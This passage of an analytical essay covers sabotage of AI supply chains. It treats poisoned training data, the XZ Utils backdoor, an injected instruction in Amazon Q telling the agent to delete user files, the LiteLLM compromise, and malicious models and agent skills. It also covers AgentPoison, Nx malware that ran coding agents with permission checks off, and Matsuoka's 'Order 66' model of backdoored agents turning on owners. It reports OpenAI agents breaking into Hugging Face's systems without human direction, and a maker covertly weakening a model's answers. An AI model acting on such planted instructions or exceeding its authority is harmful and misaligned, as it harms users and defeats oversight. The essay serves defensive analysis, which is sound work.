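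A more careful outsider would write one consistent message and put it on other people's sites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and detected comment sections on 3.4 per cent, or about 6,200. It concludes that comments are a feasible way to get poison into training data but automated advertisements are not. Developers now commonly have a model rewrite the collected text before training, which removes some kinds of poison.

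### XZ Utils

The best-known case of an outside saboteur becoming one of a project's makers involved XZ Utils, a non-AI program for compressing files. It is free, and most versions of the Linux operating system include it. One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years. From late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan sent in useful improvements, while other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that Collin was too slow. Collin gradually shared control, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

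In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor. The harmful code was hidden in compressed files that looked like test data. The script that unpacked and installed it was in the downloadable release but not in the public source, so a programmer who read the source would have missed the script. On some Linux systems, the code altered the program that handles remote logins so that anyone with a particular secret key could run commands on the machine. The backdoor resembles the signature backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe for the bank's loan model, since people who found it still could not use it without the key.

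Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on his test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March 2024. The corrupted versions had reached test editions of several Linux systems but few computers in everyday use, and there are no known victims. Nobody has established who Jia Tan was. Many specialists suspect a government because the operation took such patience, though that is weak evidence.

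### An instruction to delete everything

Amazon Q is a coding assistant that programmers can add to their editing software. Amazon had given an access token too many permissions, and in July 2025 an attacker used it to add an instruction to the assistant's source. The instruction, written in ordinary language, told the AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon's automated system included it in the official release of version 1.84.0. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, determined that the code did not run because of a syntax error, revoked the token and published a clean version.

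Matsuoka treats the error as a lucky accident and calls the case a near miss. The person who claimed responsibility told journalists that the payload was defective on purpose, as a protest against Amazon's poor security. Either account is possible, though an attacker whose payload failed has a reason to claim that he meant it to fail. In both accounts, Amazon's checks did not stop the release. The attacker also did not need to alter the model's weights, because the plan required only a normal model that follows instructions.

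### LiteLLM

Programmers who use models from several companies often do so through LiteLLM, a free package that passes requests to whichever model they choose. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two corrupted versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. Datadog Security Labs stresses that these were releases of the real project, not imitations with a similar name.

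LiteLLM's developers believe that the breach began with Trivy, a security scanner they ran on their own code, according to a copy of their notice on METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. A group known as TeamPCP had compromised Trivy five days earlier. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* attributes the LiteLLM releases to a maintainer's compromised account. These explanations could both be true if the attackers used the corrupted scanner to get the maintainer's credentials.

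The added code collected passwords, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that customers use to pay for AI models, and sent them to the attackers. It also had a bug that made it keep starting copies of itself until the computer crashed. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the compromise. Trend Micro thinks better programmers would have escaped notice and would still be stealing secrets.

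PyPI (2026) received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and blocked the package about 1 hour and 12 minutes later. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of installations automatically took the latest version. At 1,700 installations a minute for 152 minutes, that would be between about 103,000 and 129,000 corrupted copies. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports over 40,000 downloads, which may cover only one of the versions. Neither figure shows how many people were harmed, because automated systems often install the same package many times a day.

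Customers who had "pinned" LiteLLM to an exact older version were safe, and LiteLLM's own packaged server was safe for the same reason. PyPI also suggests waiting a while before installing anything new. A one-day delay would have been enough against these attackers, but not against Jia Tan, whose first corrupted release was public for about five weeks before Freund discovered the tampering. Waiting also works only if other people install the new version first.

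### Harmful files on public hubs

Anyone can upload a model to a public site such as Hugging Face, and some uploads contain ordinary malware. Pickle, an older format for storing weights, can hold instructions that the computer runs while loading the file, before anyone uses the model. Matsuoka cites a report by the security company JFrog of about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, one of which gave a stranger remote control of the computer. Newer formats that store only numbers prevent this attack, but they don't prevent backdoors in the weights themselves.

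JFrog's figure is a count of what it caught, so it can't show what share of models is harmful. A 2026 survey that Matsuoka summarises is more useful because it also gives the total number examined. The researchers examined 98,380 "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that add abilities to an AI agent, and confirmed that 157, or about one in 630, were malicious. A single actor was responsible for more than half of the malicious skills. The true rate may be higher, since the researchers closely tested only the skills that looked suspicious in a first screening.

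An attacker who controlled the hub itself could do more damage than one who could only upload files to it. During a test of their hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems, although no human had directed them to. They gained write access to some of the company's source code and tried to use its automated build system to find more credentials. Hugging Face's safeguards blocked that attempt, and its investigation found no unauthorised change to the public models, datasets or packages. This finding too comes from the victim, although Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction of about 17,600 actions.

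### What a signature proves

Matsuoka recommends that organisations keep signed lists of the files they use, with a cryptographic hash (a kind of checksum) for each. Signing a model works in three steps:

1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the model and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The publisher signs the list with a secret key.
3. The customer checks the signature with the matching public key, computes the hashes again and compares them with the list.

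If everything matches, the customer has the same files that somebody signed with that key. This helps against a thief who swaps the weights on a download site. It also gives the customer evidence, because a company that signed a corrupted file will find it hard to claim that the file came from someone else. But the check would also succeed if the company had put a backdoor in the model before signing it. The corrupted releases of XZ, for example, carried valid signatures from Jia Tan.

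A software bill of materials lists the packages, models and datasets in a product. On the day of the LiteLLM attack, a company with a good list could have found out in minutes which of its products contained version 1.82.7, but it could not have learned from the list beforehand that the version was dangerous. The list also depends on the supplier to record everything, and a supplier who has hidden something in a product is unlikely to include it.

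Recorded provenance goes further, because the build system signs a statement that it made a certain file from a certain version of the source by a certain process. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* uses LiteLLM to illustrate the danger of a package that doesn't match its public source. Customers who required this signed statement would have rejected the corrupted versions, because the attackers uploaded them directly. For XZ, a rule that every release must be built from the public source would have exposed the extra script, but not the harmful test files, which were in the source. The compromised Amazon Q release would have passed, because the attacker changed the source itself and Amazon's usual system built the release from it.

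For a trained model, the record would name the training data, the training program and the base model, and give a hash for each. The record could be accurate even if the data it identifies was poisoned. A customer could not easily check the record by repeating the training. If the maker owns the computers that produce the record, it can run one training job and document another. Having an independent party operate the recording system would make lying harder, but the customer would then have to trust that party as well.

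All of these measures establish where a file came from. They help a customer who trusts the maker but worries about tampering by someone in between. A customer who suspects the maker gains only a record that could be evidence against it later, and a customer of a closed service receives no file to check.

### A clean model in a corrupted system

LiteLLM passes every question to the model and every answer back to the user. The attackers used that position to steal passwords, but they could also have changed the questions or the answers. Examining the model's weights would not have revealed the tampering, because the weights would have been intact.

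Researchers have built backdoors of this kind. In AgentPoison, a 2024 experiment, they added false records to the document store an agent searches for guidance, without changing the model. When a request contained the trigger, the agent retrieved the false records and followed them. Matsuoka gives the average success rate as over 80 per cent, although fewer than one record in a thousand was false and ordinary performance fell by less than 1 per cent. Rebuilding the store would remove such a backdoor, which would otherwise remain even if the model were replaced.

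Criminals have also used AI agents that nobody had tampered with. In August 2025, attackers added malicious code to Nx, a software package for programmers. The code searched the victim's computer for AI coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon and tried to run them with the usual permission checks switched off, to help it find sensitive files. The agents had access to the files, and the malware could send them instructions.

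### The "Order 66" analysis

Matsuoka's paper, from August 2026, asks what it would take for many trusted agents to turn on their owners at once, as the clone soldiers do in *Star Wars*. He breaks the event down into conditions that must all hold:

- I: an agent contains a hidden rule, in its weights, its memory or the software around it;
- D: the rule stays there, dormant, until somebody needs it;
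- T: the trigger arrives;
- A: the software lets the agent carry out the harmful action;
- W: something valuable is within reach of that action;
- U: the owners fail to contain the damage and recover.

The harm also needs scale, and Matsuoka describes three ways to get it. The saboteur may put the rule in a popular model or add-on before release, and later broadcast the trigger. The saboteur may instead plant the rule after release, for example in a memory that many agents share, and then broadcast the trigger. Or infected agents may pass the rule to one another like a worm. Call wide distribution before release R₁, wide planting after release R₂, a wide broadcast of the trigger R₃ and spread between agents R₄. Then the whole event is

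I ∧ D ∧ T ∧ A ∧ W ∧ U ∧ [(R₁ ∧ R₃) ∨ (R₂ ∧ R₃) ∨ R₄]

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". A defender can prevent it by making any one of the first six conditions false. Someone who can't do that has to block every route to scale, which means stopping R₄ together with either R₃ or both R₁ and R₂. Scanning models before release therefore isn't enough, because it affects only R₁.

The worm route has its own arithmetic. Suppose there are two groups of agents. In Matsuoka's example, an infected agent in the first group infects on average 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in the second before somebody removes it. One in the second group infects 0.45 in its own group and 0.55 in the first. Within each group the infection would die out, since each agent infects fewer than one other. But the groups also reinfect each other, and the worm spreads if

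0.40 × 0.55 > (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.45)

The left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.1375, so the number of infected agents eventually grows by about 9 per cent each round. Separate safety tests of the two groups would have missed this. Matsuoka acknowledges that he made up the numbers, so they illustrate the danger of connected systems but can't be used to predict how real ones will behave.

He thinks the most dependable place to intervene is A, the permission to act. It is hard to know whether a model contains a hidden rule, but a separate program can easily block any agent from deleting a backup. An experiment called AgentWorm supports his view. Its self-spreading message succeeded in 63 per cent of trials on an unmodified agent system. In a test of defences, written warnings in the agent's instructions only reduced success from 65 to 37 per cent, while running the agent in a sealed-off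 environment reduced it to zero. None of the 82 public configurations examined had that protection switched on.

To keep laboratory results apart from real events, Matsuoka sorts the evidence about attacks into four levels:

- *Level A*: researchers built the attack and measured it under controlled conditions, as in *Sleeper Agents*.
- *Level B*: a real product or released model shows behaviour that matters for security, but nobody has established malice. CrowdStrike's result for DeepSeek-R1 would belong here, if it holds up.
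- *Level C*: somebody has confirmed a malicious file or a real compromise outside the laboratory. He puts Amazon Q here.
- *Level D*: somebody asserts a capability or a motive without an observation that others can check.

The levels apply only to single steps. Evidence at level C that each of an attack's six steps has happened somewhere does not show that the whole attack has happened. In evidence up to 5 August 2026, Matsuoka found no public case in which the whole chain occurred, and none in which forensic work had confirmed a backdoor trained into the weights of a released model. He limits both findings to the sources he reviewed, and they cannot cover incidents that companies have kept private. The second finding is weaker evidence of absence than the first, because the available tests are poor at detecting a careful maker's backdoor, whereas mass deletion of files would be hard to miss.

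The analysis fits destruction and theft much better than it fits the coding assistant that hinders rivals. That assistant needs no special permission, because the customer asked it to write code. A program that controls the assistant's actions would allow the edits, because they would be to the right file in the right project. Matsuoka acknowledges that a model with no tools at all can still give manipulated text to its user. Limits on authority can stop an agent from deleting a company's backups, but the company would still have to check the quality of the work it accepted.

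## Courts and laws on the maker's power over its model

In March 2026 the US Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. The department said it feared, among other things, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. It had no evidence that Anthropic had ever sabotaged a model. Two courts have since considered whether the department could exclude Anthropic anyway, and reached opposite results under differently worded laws.

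### The terms Anthropic refused to drop

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At first, the department did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

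That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

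On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to national security.

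Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal risk assessment came afterwards, in a four-page memo produced the following Monday by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. On Tuesday 3 March Hegseth signed designations under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which concerns national security systems, and section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notices, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and said he thought they were "very close".

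### What Anthropic could and could not alter

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during fighting if it felt someone had crossed its red lines. He wrote that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". His four reasons for saying the risk had grown were all about how the company behaved in a dispute, not findings about the model. Anthropic had insisted on its terms, asked for a role in approving operations, criticised the department in the press, and questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

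Two of them also look weaker given the court record. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to a December meeting at which Anthropic said the department would have to call it for permission to make an exception to a red line. An unnamed Anthropic executive raised the question about the operation in a conversation with a software vendor. Michael identified nothing Anthropic did to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the department before the designations that the company had no objection.

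Anthropic replied, in effect, that it has no back door into Claude Gov and no remote kill switch. Two of its executives gave the court written declarations:

- Anthropic hands the model over to the department or its main contractor, and cannot then access it, alter it or shut it down.
- It cannot see what the department asks the model.
- A delivered model does not change by itself. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it.
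- The department and outside cloud companies test each new model, and the department decides whether to use it.

The government offered no evidence against any of this, and its argument changed. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. In the final briefs, government lawyers wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would "preemptively and surreptitiously" alter a model before delivering it.

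The second argument is better than the first. A saboteur who has trained a backdoor into a model needs no further access to it, so keeping the weights fixed after delivery offers no protection. Lin answered that the department tests each model on the kinds of tasks it plans to use the model for, and that the government had given no reason to think these tests would miss tampering. She described the evidence before her fairly, but the government could have cited Anthropic's own *Sleeper Agents* study, whose backdoored models would pass a test that lacked the trigger. Her ruling rested on the evidence the two sides presented, so it does not establish that the department's tests would catch a backdoored model.

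The government's argument applies equally to every other supplier. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. If every maker could hide something in its model, that is a reason for caution about all of them and does not explain why the department excluded only Anthropic. According to Lin, the only remaining point specific to Anthropic was the department's claim that it no longer trusted the company.

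Anthropic's open refusal of the department's terms seems to be weak evidence, in either direction, about whether it would secretly sabotage its model. A company that strongly objects to a use of its product has a motive for sabotage that an indifferent supplier lacks. But a company that planned to cheat could have signed the contract and trained the restrictions into the model without telling anyone. The government's lawyers themselves said Anthropic might do this whatever the contract allowed, which implies that accepting the terms would not have removed the risk.

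The government's side gained better evidence in June, when the hidden limit on Claude Fable 5 showed that Anthropic was able and willing to weaken a model's answers without telling the customers affected. That was three months after the designations, so it cannot have been a reason for them, and it happened on a commercial service that Anthropic runs itself. Anthropic's defence in court depends on the department holding a fixed copy of the model, whereas a business that buys access over the internet relies on a system that Anthropic can change at any time.

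### What counts as sabotage in law

Both statutes define a supply chain risk by listing things that somebody might do to a system:

- Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or "otherwise subvert" it.
- Section 4713 concerns "any person" who might sabotage the technology in question, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it.

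The second is broader in two ways. The person need not be an adversary, and "manipulate" is a milder word than "subvert".

On 27 August 2026 Lin set aside the designation under section 3252. She held that the section covers "covert acts or hacks", not a position a company takes openly in a contract dispute. Congress was worried that suppliers would introduce counterfeit or malicious code, and the department's own 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". In her view, a supplier doesn't become an adversary by asking probing questions or being stubborn about a contract.

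This comes close to the three-part test for sabotage. Anthropic's restrictions were deliberate, and the department thought they worked against its interests, but nobody had concealed them. Lin required some articulable basis for suspecting a covert act and found none. She did not require proof that sabotage had already happened, because the statute concerns risk.

Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped steps that Congress and the department's own rules required. He did not explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary responsible for intelligence, but came from the man negotiating the contract. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president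 had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling leaves the department free to stop buying Claude.

The designation under section 4713 went straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. In April three judges refused to suspend it while they considered the case, though they acknowledged "novel and difficult questions" (order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The law firm Jones Walker reports that they also asked the parties whether, and how, Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivering them. Anthropic's answer was strong on the period after delivery but much weaker on the period before it.

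On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation, in the ordinary sense of the word, when it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. Anthropic's later request for a rehearing, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, quotes the majority's definition of "manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

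Anthropic had argued that a bad motive was necessary, because judges should read the rest of the list in light of the words "sabotage" and "maliciously". Lawyers often interpret a general word at the end of a list this way. If a rule forbids players from kicking, biting or otherwise touching an opponent, it presumably doesn't forbid shaking hands. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority rejected this argument because "manipulate" does not always imply bad intent. The wording gives the majority some support, since Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and a person can extract data for many reasons.

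The majority also found "ample support" for the department's judgement about the risk, as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Katsas pointed out that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing things government users asked for. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract permitted Claude's use in an overseas operation, apparently the same episode that Lin had found insignificant. He wrote that because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the department could reasonably worry that a defence system that depended on Claude might "fail to engage".

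Lin had found that the usage policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. Both judges could be right if they are describing different times, because a company that can't control a model after delivery may still have trained it beforehand to refuse certain requests. This leaves open whether Anthropic had trained Claude Gov to refuse the two forbidden uses. The refusals Lin describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory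 supply updates.

In her dissent, Henderson objected that Congress had not meant the law to cover a dispute like this. According to MeriTalk, she thought Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that an American company which openly builds safety restrictions into its product is a different matter. Under the majority's decision, she wrote, a contractor must "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* has her arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition. That contradicts her own words, and the summary has probably lost a "not".)

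If the maker of the coding assistant that hinders rivals secretly gave the department worse code, that would be sabotage under either statute, on any of these readings. If the maker instead announced that the assistant would refuse certain military projects, the majority's reading could still cover it, but Lin's and Henderson's would not. Taken literally, "arrange, operate, or control" describes what every company does when it trains a model. In practice, then, the main limit on the law is the secretary's judgement about which arrangements endanger national security.

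The majority's view makes more sense as a concern about relying on a supplier. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief on the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier's power to withhold or alter a critical technology can be a risk even if it intends no sabotage. This is surely true, since a commander whose defence system fails is no safer because the supplier had honourable reasons. But a buyer with that worry can choose another product, as Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The designation goes further by labelling the maker a threat and stopping other contractors from using its product in their work for the department.

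The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its opinions on AI policy. The majority also thought the process was fair, because the department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and let it contest the decision afterwards. Lin thought an earlier hearing would have mattered, because Anthropic could have corrected the department's mistaken belief that the company controlled deployed models.

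Neither court found that Anthropic had sabotaged anything. The majority asked whether the secretary had enough support for his judgement, which is much easier to show than that the judgement was correct. Neither that decision nor Lin's ruling is evidence of whether Claude has a backdoor, because no court had the weights examined.

### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the majority has turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also argues that the secretary bypassed the statute's protections on notice and response, that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier decisions on due process, and that the majority ignored plain evidence of retaliation. A week later the former CIA director Leon Panetta,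 other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. It said the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is surprising, because the judges had found the questions novel. The full court has not announced a decision.

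In the meantime, both rulings apply. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the designation under section 4713 as fully in force, although Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the one under section 3252. The government had also appealed Lin's March preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which paused that appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

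### What the law requires of makers

The American statutes let the government exclude a supplier it considers risky, but they don't make anyone look for hidden behaviour. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with tampering more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the maker must take measures to prevent and detect the poisoning of data and pre-trained components. An amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

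These provisions would help if an outsider had corrupted the training data and the maker looked carefully, but a maker is not an unauthorised third party in its own system. Snoogle's loan model would count as high-risk because it decides who gets credit, yet the Act lets the maker of such a system carry out the required assessment itself. Snoogle would probably be breaching other duties, such as the duty to describe the system's limitations accurately, but it would be unlikely to report this. A general-purpose coding assistant would usually not count as high-risk.

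The Act gives regulators more power over general-purpose models, the kind that coding assistants run on. Makers of the most capable models must test them and protect them against cyberattacks. Article 92 also allows the European Commission to evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and to request access to it, including its source code. An inspector with the weights and training data would have a reasonable chance of finding a crude backdoor, but no known method reliably finds a carefully hidden one. The Commission would also need a reason to investigate first, and the victims of a well-hidden limit may not know they have anything to report.

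Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, but how much they could reveal depends on what the auditors examine. An auditor checking whether a company follows its own safety procedures might find that an engineer had changed the training data without approval. If the company's leadership had ordered the change and everyone required had approved it, the same auditor might find nothing wrong. Examining the model itself would be more useful, particularly with access to the training data, which the successful teams had in Marks and colleagues' exercise.

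On 29 September 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Trump signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies, including Anthropic. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is not legally enforceable.

Internal controls mainly catch employees who act without permission. A board committee might uncover a chief executive's private scheme if its members were independent of him, but it would be unlikely to expose something the board itself had approved. An outside auditor could expose it only if it had the right to see whatever it asked for and to publish what it found. An auditor that the company chooses, pays and can dismiss also has reasons to soften its criticism.

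Amodei has also promised that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company. He proposed them on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would accept them too. Depending on the terms, such evaluators could watch training as it happened, read the instructions to staff and talk to engineers. They could then find evidence of intent that examining the weights cannot provide. They should easily discover a limit like the one on Fable 5, because Anthropic had written it down.

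The evaluators' success would still depend on what the company let them see. An outsider who interviewed the engineers at Crypto AG would have met many honest people who knew nothing about its real owners. Evaluators would be weakest against a government that compelled the maker to tamper with its model, because that government could also order them to keep quiet. An evaluator who answered to an institution in another country would be harder to silence, but a company that does classified work for its own government could hardly give that evaluator full access.
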